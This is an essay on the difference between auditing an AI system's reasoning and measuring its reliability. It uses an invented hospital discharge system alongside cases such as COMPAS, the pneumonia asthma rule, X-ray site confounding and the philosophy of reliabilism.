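# Auditability and Reliability: Inspecting a System's Reasoning and Depending on Its Outputs

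## The two properties and why neither implies the other

Auditability is the degree to which people can inspect how a system reached a given output. Reliability is the probability that a system gives an acceptable output under stated operating conditions, meaning the range and frequency of the cases it will meet in use. It covers all the outputs the system will give under those conditions, most of which do not exist yet, regardless of how the system reaches them. Writing on artificial intelligence (AI) often groups both properties under trustworthiness, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

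In a hypothetical hospital, a system decides whether to admit each of 20,000 patients a year or send them home, and an error is a patient sent home who needed admission. A system could avoid this error entirely by admitting everyone, so every version compared below admits the same share of patients. A doctor who wants to know why the system sent a particular patient home is asking about auditability, while a manager who wants to know how many of the next 20,000 patients it will wrongly send home is asking about reliability. At 99% reliability, the manager should expect about 200 errors a year, and at 99.9%, about 20.

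### Reliability, accuracy and consistency

Engineers had a definition of reliability long before they applied it to AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition from an international standard, which describes reliability as an item's ability to do what is required of it "without failure" over a set period and under set conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence. For the hospital, the failure is a wrong discharge, the envelope is the patients who actually come to it, and the evidence is a record of what happened to the patients it discharged. If the supplier changes the model or the laboratory changes a test,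 the old reliability figure no longer applies, because it was measured on a different system.

Accuracy is narrower than reliability. It is the share of correct outputs on one set of cases. Suppose the hospital tries its system on 1,000 old records, all of patients under 70, and finds 10 wrong discharges. Accuracy on that set is 99%. Suppose also that a fifth of the real patients are 70 or older, and that the system is correct for only 90% of them. Reliability in use is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.972, and the hospital should expect 560 wrong discharges a year, rather than the 200 implied by the test result. The test set left out the patients on whom the system does worst, which is why NIST wants accuracy figures to come from test sets that represent the expected use.

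Consistency means giving the same result when the same case is run again. A consistent system can still be unreliable, though consistency is easy to mistake for reliability because an erratic system is hard to depend on. For example, a rule that sends home everyone with a normal temperature will always send home patients who have a serious infection but no fever. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make consistency one of four dimensions of reliability, along with robustness (holding up when conditions change), predictability (knowing when failure is likely) and safety (limits on how bad a failure can be). They treat reliability as a profile of scores, whereas the definition above uses a single probability. Their warning that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one highly reliable within its operating envelope, applies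 to both definitions.

### What there is to inspect

An inspector at the hospital would probably ask first for the event log. A typical line might read "Tuesday, 23:40, pulse 96, temperature 36.8, output 'home'". From this the inspector can establish that the system ran, which figures it used, and perhaps that a nurse mistyped one of them, but the log may not show why those figures led to "home". NIST makes a similar distinction, assigning "what happened" to transparency, "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability.

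Regulation nevertheless relies heavily on logs and paperwork. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and archived performance logs. The paper also uses "auditability" more broadly, to mean that a system and the processes around it can be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. By that definition, a system with excellent records could qualify even if nobody could interpret its internal workings. A doctor deciding whether to act on an output needs auditability in the narrower sense, which is the ability to inspect how that output came about.

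Source code reveals more than a log. In a neural network, a program that learns from examples, the nearest equivalent is the weights, the numbers set by training. Having the code or the weights is less informative than it sounds. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel separates knowledge of the algorithm, knowledge of how the code carries it out, and knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion with particular hardware and data. She argues that none of these guarantees another. If a hospital scale reports pounds where the program expects kilograms, the algorithm and the code are both correct, and only an inspection of that particular run will reveal the fault. Someone who has a neural network's weights and the patient's data can, at least for a smaller network, trace the response of every unit through to the final answer, but may still be unable to tell why the network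 got the case right or how much each unit contributed.

An explanation of a system's output may misdescribe the computation that produced it. A language model can give an explanation in its reasoning trace (also known as its chain of thought), the intermediate text it writes before its answer. Other tools construct an explanation afterwards. Creel describes LIME, which queries a diagnostic model from outside on cases similar to one patient's and fits a simple linear model to the answers, so that a doctor can see which symptoms seem to have counted. Experiments are needed to determine how faithful either kind of explanation is, meaning how well it reflects the process that produced the output. Pan and colleagues note that a trace can be unfaithful even when the final answer is correct.

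That leaves the computation itself, the operations that turned a pulse and a temperature into "home". The doctor can redo the calculation if the system adds six numbers, but not if it is a large network. Philosophers call this condition opacity. The usual starting point is *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009), which defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t just when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce.

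Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, find two separate obstacles in that definition: a person may have no access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to survey them, that is, check them all in the time available. The hospital could face both. The doctors have no access while the supplier keeps the network on its own servers, and if the supplier hands everything over, they have far more arithmetic than they could check. Creel corrects this account by locating the difficulty in size rather than speed. People can read the records after the run has finished, but for some programs a line-by-line check would take longer than a human life.

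In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) criticizes Humphreys's wording because it is unclear what the "epistemically relevant elements" are. If they are large, such as the overall result for one time step of a simulation, a scientist may well know them all, and then the process is not opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart would rather call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits auditability well, since that also comes in degrees. Humphreys's reference to a particular person is still worth keeping, because a scoring card can be opaque to a patient who has never seen it but clear to the doctor who carries it.

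### Audits that look only at outputs

Many audits inspect none of these things. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that recent audits of the most advanced AI systems have relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs. They contrast this with white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal activity, and with access to surrounding material such as training methods, data and the developer's own test results.

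The best-known audit of an algorithm examined it from outside. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a risk score that supports bail decisions in the United States, and found that it wrongly marked black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. This finding, based on scores and outcomes, does not explain how COMPAS arrived at any one person's score.

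*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the audit firm Eticas, demonstrates its method on published benchmark figures for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The test places personal email addresses in the model's input and counts how often the model discloses them. It disclosed them in 0% of trials when given no examples of such a disclosure, 51% when given one, and 84% when given three, which earns a grade of E on the firm's scale. Because the failure rate varies so much with the test conditions, it means little when reported without them. The rates also do not explain why the model disclosed any particular address.

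Outside testing is still valuable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum that auditors should have, because they can choose their own inputs, including situations that have not yet arisen, and observe what the actual system does. Their observations are sound for the inputs they tried, but apply to other inputs only if the test resembles the use, which was the problem with the patients over 70. A hospital whose supplier advertises an "independently audited" product should find out whether the auditor studied how outputs came about or counted how often they were wrong, because only the count is direct evidence about reliability.

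### Four versions of the hospital system

Auditability and reliability can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. The versions in the table are all invented, and each serves 20,000 patients a year.

| Version | What the staff can inspect | Reliability | Patients wrongly sent home in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | Everything: a published card gives points for six measurements, and a doctor can redo the sum | 95% | 1,000 |
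| Tested protocol | Everything: a published chart of forty questions, which doctors have revised for years against patients' outcomes | 99.9% | 20 |
| Sealed model | Nothing: a neural network on the supplier's servers returns "admit" or "home" | 99.9% | 20 |
| Sealed model at another hospital | Nothing: the same network, now deciding about much older patients than those it learned from | 95% | 1,000 |

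Auditability does not imply reliability, because a system can be fully open to inspection and still often be wrong. The points score is one such system. A doctor can follow the calculation from the pulse reading to the result and will find no mistake in the addition, because the error is in the card, which gives no points for a symptom that matters. As a result, nearly three patients a day are sent home who should have stayed.

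Reliability does not imply auditability, because the sealed model is almost always right but closed to inspection. Its accuracy does not depend on whether anyone can inspect it. If the supplier published the weights tomorrow, the staff could inspect more than before, but there would still be 20 wrong discharges. Moving the network to the other hospital changes its reliability without changing its auditability. The weights are the same and the staff can see equally little at both sites, but the network makes fifty times as many errors at the second.

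Invented cases are enough to show that neither property implies the other, since one possible exception disproves an implication. They cannot show how common the exceptions are. Open systems may tend to improve faster, because someone who can read the card can also notice the missing symptom and add it, but that correlation would need its own evidence.

Real systems come close to both mixed cases. NIST lists both "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" and inaccurate but transparent ones as undesirable. Creel reports that teams whose neural networks make successful diagnoses often cannot give reasons for them, and that doctors have declined to use such diagnostic aids even where studies had shown that they reduce error. In her example of the opposite case, from cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same calculation in two standard software packages and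 compared the results. The comparison revealed coding errors that the field had not noticed, even though specialists can read the code.

NIST cautions that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, and to keep checking as the system changes. The sealed model wrongly sends home 20 patients whether or not anyone counts them, but the hospital has to count them to know, and cannot rely on the supplier's word instead. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers may be justified in believing the results of an opaque process when grounds outside the process show it to be reliable. This is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process.

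Some engineers would count the soundness of a system's reasoning as part of its reliability. Pan and colleagues, for example, treat a correct answer after an invalid reasoning trace as a failure. Suppose a language model rightly sends a patient home after writing that the blood test was normal, when nobody had taken any blood. Their rule would count this as a failure even though the discharge was correct. The rule has some merit, because a right answer based on an invented premise is poor evidence that the next answer will be right. Still, the hospital learns more by recording such cases separately than by adding them to the count of wrong discharges. Even under the stricter rule, neither property would imply the other, because a model can reason unsoundly in a trace that anyone can inspect, and may reason soundly when nobody can inspect its reasoning. But nobody could certify a model whose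 reasoning is hidden as reliable in this stricter sense without some way of examining it.

### Kroll's objection

Kroll rejects the premise that some systems are beyond understanding, calling it a category error and, in his title, a fallacy. People build software for a purpose, and before they put it to use they decide, well or badly, that it is adequate for it. Others can examine that decision. They can understand the system, in Kroll's terms, intensionally through its design (its purpose, and which alternatives the builders rejected and why) or extensionally through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. When outsiders can do neither, the cause is usually the power of whoever controls the system. Kroll calls it malpractice when the builders themselves cannot account for a harmful system. He does not accept complexity as an excuse, because complex aviation systems come with robust guarantees.

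Much of Kroll's argument is right, and it applies directly to the sealed model. The seal is a term in a contract, so the supplier could disclose which patients the network learned from, how it performed on older patients, and who chose the threshold for admission. A hospital with any bargaining power should insist on all of this. Given Kroll's argument, anyone who describes a system as opaque should also say to whom it is opaque and who chose to make it so.

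The two properties remain distinct, however, because neither form of understanding explains an individual output. Extensional understanding comes from measuring what the system does, so it is evidence about reliability. Intensional understanding covers why the supplier built the network as it did. The doctor who wants to know what about the patient at 23:40 led to "home" can't learn it from either. Kroll acknowledges this, and he thinks mechanistic explanation is far less important than careful validation. He also holds that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. He points out that wrong answers come with explanations too, often plausible ones, and that people are inclined to believe a machine. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

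Kroll's real disagreement with Creel is over which question is worth the effort. Kroll would have the hospital establish that the model suits its patients. Creel thinks users are also justified in wanting to see the process behind a result, partly because they often have no independent way to check the result. The hospital can eventually check results independently, because many of the patients it wrongly sends home will come back sicker, but the doctor on duty at 23:40 cannot wait for that.

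## How reliable a high-stakes decision needs its source to be

Whether 99% reliability is enough for the hospital to act on the system's outputs depends on the number of decisions, the harm each error does, and whether anyone can undo it. At that rate, 20,000 decisions a year produce about 200 wrong discharges. A system that sent 20,000 appointment reminders at the same reliability would also make about 200 errors, but a clerk could correct most of them the next morning.

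### From a limit on harm to an error rate

If the hospital will tolerate only one wrong discharge in its 20,000 decisions a year, the system must be at least 99.995% reliable. The tested protocol and the sealed model, the best of the four versions described earlier, are each 99.9% reliable, so they make twenty times as many errors as the hospital would accept.

One a year is a severe limit, and the hospital needs a reason for it. Suppose that nine in ten wrongly discharged patients come back within a day or two and recover after treatment, while the tenth dies or suffers permanent injury. Where treatment can undo the harm, the hospital can count the cost, perhaps three extra days in bed for each patient, and compare it with the cost of a better system. Nothing the hospital spends afterwards will restore a patient who has suffered permanent harm, so it has to set that limit beforehand. The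 calculation then needs one more term:

highest tolerable error rate = permanent harms tolerated per year ÷ (decisions per year × share of errors that do permanent harm)

A limit of one permanent harm a year allows an error rate of 1 ÷ (20,000 × 0.1), or 1 in 2,000, which is a reliability of 99.95%. If every wrong discharge did permanent harm, the allowed error rate would go back to 1 in 20,000.

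These rates are averages. A system with an error rate of 1 in 20,000 will still make two or more errors in about one year out of four, if its errors are independent. To be 95% sure of no more than one error in a given year, a hospital needs a rate nearer 1 in 56,000, and demonstrating even the 1 in 20,000 rate would take more patients than it sees in a year. The limit is easier to meet if the system makes fewer decisions. At 99.9% reliability, the hospital could expect one wrong discharge a year if the system decided for only 1,000 patients.

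Someone still has to decide about the other 19,000 patients. If doctors working alone would wrongly send home 60 of the 20,000, the sealed model's 20 errors are 40 fewer, even though they exceed the limit. Missing the limit is a good reason to add a check or look for a better system, but not to return to a method that makes more errors.

### Explanations that come too late

The practical argument for reliability is mostly that an explanation can come too late. A system might wrongly send a patient home on Tuesday night, and the patient might die before a doctor reads the system's reasoning on Wednesday morning. Only a correct output or a check before the discharge would have helped that patient. The explanation may still help later patients if it leads someone to repair the fault.

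A person can check a system's reasoning before acting on its output if there is enough time. Some decisions, such as emergency braking in a car, leave none. The hospital's system handles about 55 patients a day. If a doctor needs ten minutes to read and judge the reasoning in each case, that comes to about nine hours of work a day, every day of the year, or about two full-time posts. If the doctor has to examine each patient again to judge it properly, and this takes forty minutes, the total is more than 36 hours a day. The hospital might then check one case in ten at random. Even if the doctor caught every error in those cases, a system that is 99% reliable would still wrongly send home about 180 patients a year.

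A reliable system can still lead to unreliable decisions when a person decides whether to act on its output. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and could then revise their answers after seeing the output of a system that was 86% accurate. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the system, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Trusting a system too much can also make decisions worse. In another study the paper cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

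The hospital should therefore apply its limit to the final discharges, after the doctor has accepted or overruled the system. Buijsman uses these findings to argue that even someone who cares only about outcomes should want explanations, because explanations might help people judge when to rely on a system. He concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against using it.

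### Reliability as a ground for belief

Philosophers have also asked whether someone can be justified in believing a conclusion without being able to explain how it came about. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that they can, and did not assume that a person with a justified belief must be able to state the justification. For example, he holds that a belief learned from excellent evidence can still be justified after the person has forgotten the evidence.

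Goldman argues that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning "the tendency of a process to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". This theory is called process reliabilism. Suppose a man believes a complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. The belief could not be false, yet he is not justified in holding it, so the problem must be how he arrived at it. Goldman also observes that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, often produce error, while good ones, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, generally produce truth.

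Justification on this account comes in degrees. Someone who looks carefully at a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified in believing it is one than someone who glimpses it from far away, because close, careful looking is less often wrong. For Goldman, a process that starts from other beliefs need only be conditionally reliable, meaning that its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are true, but those input beliefs must also be justified. The hospital's network could be conditionally reliable and still send the wrong patients home if nurses often mistyped the pulse.

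Goldman does not require perfect reliability for a belief to be justified, and he leaves the threshold vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places it below 1.0 but presumably well above 0.5, which is far too loose for the hospital. At 99% reliability, a doctor may well be justified in believing that any given patient's discharge is safe, but the hospital will still make 200 errors a year. Buijsman separates epistemic justification, which concerns belief, from normative justification, which concerns whether people may use the system at all. Goldman's theory addresses only epistemic justification, so deciding whether the hospital may use the system also requires calculating the harm from its errors.

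Reliability that nobody has checked may also not be enough to justify a belief. The encyclopedia describes an example by the philosopher Laurence BonJour, in which a man named Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, which strikes many people as wrong. A doctor using the sealed model would be in much the same position if the model were 99.9% reliable but nobody had ever measured its reliability.

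Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism helps with this. It starts from Goldman's principle and replaces the reliable process with a reliable computer simulation. The researcher need not follow the simulation's steps, but anyone who claims it is reliable must give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. For instance, if a simulation of where people choose to live depends on a random-number generator that does not produce random numbers, its results are untrustworthy however well the rest of the program works. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

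They name four sources of such reasons. Verification and validation are the strongest. Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the world. Robustness analysis tests whether differently built models agree, as when researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations shows which techniques have worked before. Expert knowledge is the weakest source on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. For the hospital, validation would mean following up discharged patients, and it matters most because it measures the errors the hospital wants to avoid.

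### Durán's two kinds of justification

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts it with the view that people must see inside an algorithm to be justified in believing its outputs. Under justification by transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm reached it that way. Under justification by reliability, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and people must have specified, coded and maintained it using what Durán calls reliability indicators.

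He divides these indicators into three types:

- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, along with the handling of data, testing, and tolerance of new conditions. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing, with cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism.
- Computer-based scientific practice concerns whether the algorithm draws on expert knowledge and accepted theories, and whether its categories make sense in the field where people use it.
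- The social construction of reliability is the work of debating, testing and replicating results, through which a community decides whether to accept them and under what conditions.

BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for drugs, shows how the two kinds of justification differ. It identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A defender of transparency would trace the links in its data, which show that baricitinib inhibits a protein associated with the virus entering cells. Durán looks instead at whether the search method had worked elsewhere and whether the system incorporated sound biomedical knowledge. He also considers the debate after the announcement, when other researchers warned that the drug might harm patients with weak immune systems. That debate helped establish when doctors could rely on the result.

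Durán argues that good technical performance and expert knowledge are each necessary but not sufficient for justification. He does not say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. "Most of the time" is too loose a standard for the hospital to use, since a system that was right 60% of the time would meet it. His account is more useful as a guide to what evidence to collect than as a test the sealed model could pass or fail. It also leaves unclear whether the indicators are evidence that an algorithm is reliable or part of what makes it reliable, which matters for the criminal-faces case below.

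### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London, whom Buijsman groups with Durán as a critic of mandatory explanations, argues that doctors have long depended on results they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They also make many judgements from experience that neither they nor their colleagues can fully explain.

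Treatments with good explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. London gives a similar account of high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The investigators stopped the trial early because more of those people were developing cancer and dying.

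London concludes from cases like these that where people understand the causes poorly, careful testing is better evidence than a plausible explanation. Preferring less accurate systems therefore puts patients at risk. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when nobody has shown that simplicity benefits patients enough to offset the extra errors. If the hospital chose the points score over the sealed model because doctors can read the score, it would make 980 more wrong discharges a year. If a tenth of those led to death or lasting injury, 98 more patients a year would be harmed.

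His criticism applies to the blanket rule, and an open system need not be less accurate. The tested protocol is as reliable as the sealed model, so the hospital could choose it without wrongly sending home more patients. Buijsman notes that several studies have failed to find a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The hospital would have to measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing an open system from those on offer.

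London's comparison with drugs also implies heavy obligations for the seller of an opaque system, so a hospital can't use the example of aspirin to defend an untested network. He wants regulators to restrict each system to tasks for which someone has validated it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants each system tested against standard care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, and audited again as conditions change. He applies the same restriction to a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The sealed model would need new validation before the second hospital could rely on it, because the patients there are much older.

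### Which cases count

The hospital will face a well-known problem with reliabilism as soon as it tries to state a reliability figure. Only a type of process that can happen many times has a success rate, and every event belongs to many types. Goldman noticed this in his original paper. If someone defines the type so narrowly that it occurs only once, the process is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

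Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate the difficulty with Smith, who sees a maple tree through a window. The process that leads her to believe it is a maple can be classed as vision, as judging trees by their leaves, or as identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. These types have very different success rates. Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism is "radically incomplete" and implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified until reliabilists say which type counts.

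Conee and Feldman ask for a rule for choosing the type of process whose reliability matters. The rule must be principled, give defensible verdicts, and not bring in another theory of justification under a new name. Choosing the type case by case to match a verdict already reached explains nothing, just as it explains nothing to say after every horse race that the suitable type of horse won. Everyday categories such as "careful looking" fail because each belief falls under several of them, and because the beliefs within one category are not all equally justified. Scientific categories also fail, since the same event can be an electrochemical process, a visual process and an act of face recognition. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

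The hospital has the same problem with an 82-year-old patient. On the earlier figures, a system could be right for 99% of patients under 70, 90% of those aged 70 or over, and 97.2% of all patients. The manager estimating next year's total needs the 97.2% figure, but the doctor deciding about this patient should use 90%, because age is known to affect how often the system fails. A narrower group, such as patients over 80 with heart disease who arrive at night, could be more informative if the hospital had seen enough of them. If it has seen only three, three correct discharges are weak evidence about the next one.

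In practice, one can answer the generality problem by stating which class of cases a reliability figure covers and choosing that class to suit the decision at hand. Durán allows that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, reportedly did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure of correctness, but a difference this large is good reason not to apply one country's reliability figure to another.

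This reply is enough for setting limits. The hospital can require a maximum error rate for patients over 70 as well as for all patients, and add other groups when it has reason to think the system does worse on them. The reply doesn't answer Conee and Feldman, who want a general rule for when a belief is justified. Measuring a success rate carefully also requires knowing which differences between patients matter. That knowledge may come from medicine or past errors, and sometimes from studying how the system works.

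### The classifier of "criminal" faces

In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Wu and Zhang trained four classifiers to tell criminals from non-criminals, using photographs of 1,856 people, nearly half of them convicted criminals. They claimed the results showed that inferring criminality from faces is valid. Durán reports that their best classifier, a neural network, was right about 95% of the time, but he still calls it unreliable. A critic can fairly ask how a reliabilist could reject a system with such high accuracy.

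The 0.954 that Durán cites is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen criminal's photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal's, rather than its accuracy, the share of photographs it classifies correctly. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) quotes the original paper as reporting 89.51% accuracy, which is still well above chance.

Durán's main objection is that the network has no connection with what researchers know about crime. It sorts photographs by facial features such as the curve of the mouth, and takes no account of the laws and social conditions that criminality depends on, or of any theory of why people offend. He adds that developers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. A critic can raise both objections without examining the network's weights, knowing only what goes in, what comes out, and what experts know about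 the relation between them.

This objection is a good reason to suspect the outputs, but it doesn't by itself prove them wrong. Aspirin relieved pain for decades before anyone could connect it with an accepted theory of pain. If a face classifier correctly identified criminals in every population where people used it, it would be reliable by the first part of Durán's definition, however strange that seemed. Durán partly allows for this, accepting that pure data analysis can become trustworthy once researchers have tested its results and fitted them into a wider body of knowledge. The missing theory is therefore best treated as a reason to demand stronger tests.

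The tests on the face classifier were weak. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* attributes high scores in this line of research to poor experimental design, in which some extraneous factor varied with the labels. For example, if the photographs of criminals came from one source and the others from another, a network could score well by learning to tell the sources apart. Wu and Zhang retrained their network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the network couldn't find a pattern in just any set of labels, but it doesn't rule out a confounding factor, because random labels would also break the link with that factor.

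Another problem is that nearly half the people in the test set are criminals. Where criminals are rarer, more of the people the classifier marks as criminals will be marked wrongly, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose it were 90% accurate for criminals and non-criminals alike, and the police used it in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals. It would correctly mark 90 criminals and wrongly mark 990 other people, so only one in twelve of those it marked would be a criminal.

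A reliabilist can reject the classifier without looking at how the network computes its answers, but has to examine where the photographs came from, how the researchers labelled them, and whether the test resembled the intended use. Inspecting the network might also have exposed the fault. Durán acknowledges that a defender of explanation tools could use them to show that the network was ignoring the scientifically relevant features. His contrast between reliabilism and transparency is less sharp than his definitions suggest, because someone who sees that a verdict of "criminal" rests on the shape of a mouth has a reason to doubt it.

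The sealed model could have a similar fault. Suppose the supplier tested it on old records in which patients who needed admission had usually been given a second blood test because a doctor was already worried about them. The model could reach 99.9% on those records by checking for the second test, but fail on new arrivals whom no doctor has seen. The hospital could discover this by asking how the supplier assembled the records, or by running the model on new arrivals while doctors still made the decisions.

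## What inspection provides that a success rate does not

A success rate on the supplier's old records would not reveal that the sealed model depended on the second blood test. Finding faults like this is one use of inspection. People also need it to contest decisions about themselves and to establish who is responsible when a decision causes harm.

### The asthma patients in the pneumonia data

The best-known hidden fault in medical AI comes from a mid-1990s research project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC, the measure Durán cites for the face classifier,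 is here how often a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.

The researchers also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from them.

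Nobody had read this rule in the neural networks, but the researchers assumed the networks had learned it too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients. They kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial because they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive care, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could fix that by changing one number.

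Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a method that produces a model people can read. The model adds up separate terms:

risk score = baseline + one term for each feature + one term for each of ten pairs of features

A doctor can view each term as a graph, and the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score) converts the total score to a probability of death. A baseline score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, and one point raises the risk to about 23%. An expert can delete or redraw one graph without changing the others. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so the model was roughly as accurate as they were on this dataset.

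The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two more that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients receive care sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, says that the old rule-based model had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, but that the neural network had probably learned both patterns. Reading one model therefore may not reveal every fault in another.

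The hospital could have the same problem. Suppose 100 of its 20,000 patients each year have both asthma and pneumonia, and its doctors have always admitted them, with good results. If the supplier's records count patients as needing admission only when they died or nearly died, a model that would send all 100 home makes almost no errors on those records, and testing it on more records of the same kind would not reveal the problem. In use, it could add 100 wrong discharges to the expected 20, lowering its reliability from 99.9% to 99.4%.

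London, who generally puts careful testing ahead of explanation, denies that the pneumonia case shows a need for readable models. He argues that the network correctly predicted a lower risk of death for asthma patients given the care that hospitals normally provide. The mistake was to use that prediction to judge who would die without that care. London points out that every patient's outcome reflects treatment, and that even a simple system with fuller data on treatment would learn how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. His remedy is again to restrict a system to the tasks it has been validated for. He also warns that people may mistake an association they can read in a model for a cause they can act on.

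London's diagnosis is correct. Reading the model showed what it had learned, but seeing that the rule was dangerous took medical knowledge, and a harmful rule that sounded plausible might have gone unnoticed. His remedy is harder to apply. Ordinary test records have the same bias as the training records, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change patients' care to collect better ones. A trial might have exposed the fault, but perhaps only after some asthma patients were harmed. Reading the rules identified the group at risk before any trial began. This is a good argument for inspecting models before testing them on patients, but a weaker one for using only readable models, because the researchers found the asthma problem by reading one model and drew a conclusion about another.

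### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Testing a system at a new site can expose some hidden faults without anyone inspecting the model. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

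The likely reason is that the network had learned to recognise where an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so the source of an image was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Ranking the test images by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The source doesn't help distinguish between patients within a single hospital, because it is the same for all of them.

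The poorer result in Indiana was evidence of a problem, and inspection helped to explain it. The researchers trained another network to identify the source of an image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps showed that the regions that influenced it most included the corners of the image, where technicians place metal markers. The images therefore contained information about their source, but these results don't show how much the pneumonia network depended on it, and the Indiana patients may have differed in other ways. A hospital considering the sealed model should therefore ask for results from sites that supplied none of the training data. If those results are worse, inspection can help the supplier find what to fix.

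### The Post Office prosecutions

In 1999 the UK Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system with no AI, for the sub-postmasters who ran its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls in a branch's accounts. The Post Office treated these as evidence of theft or fraud and brought private prosecutions. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

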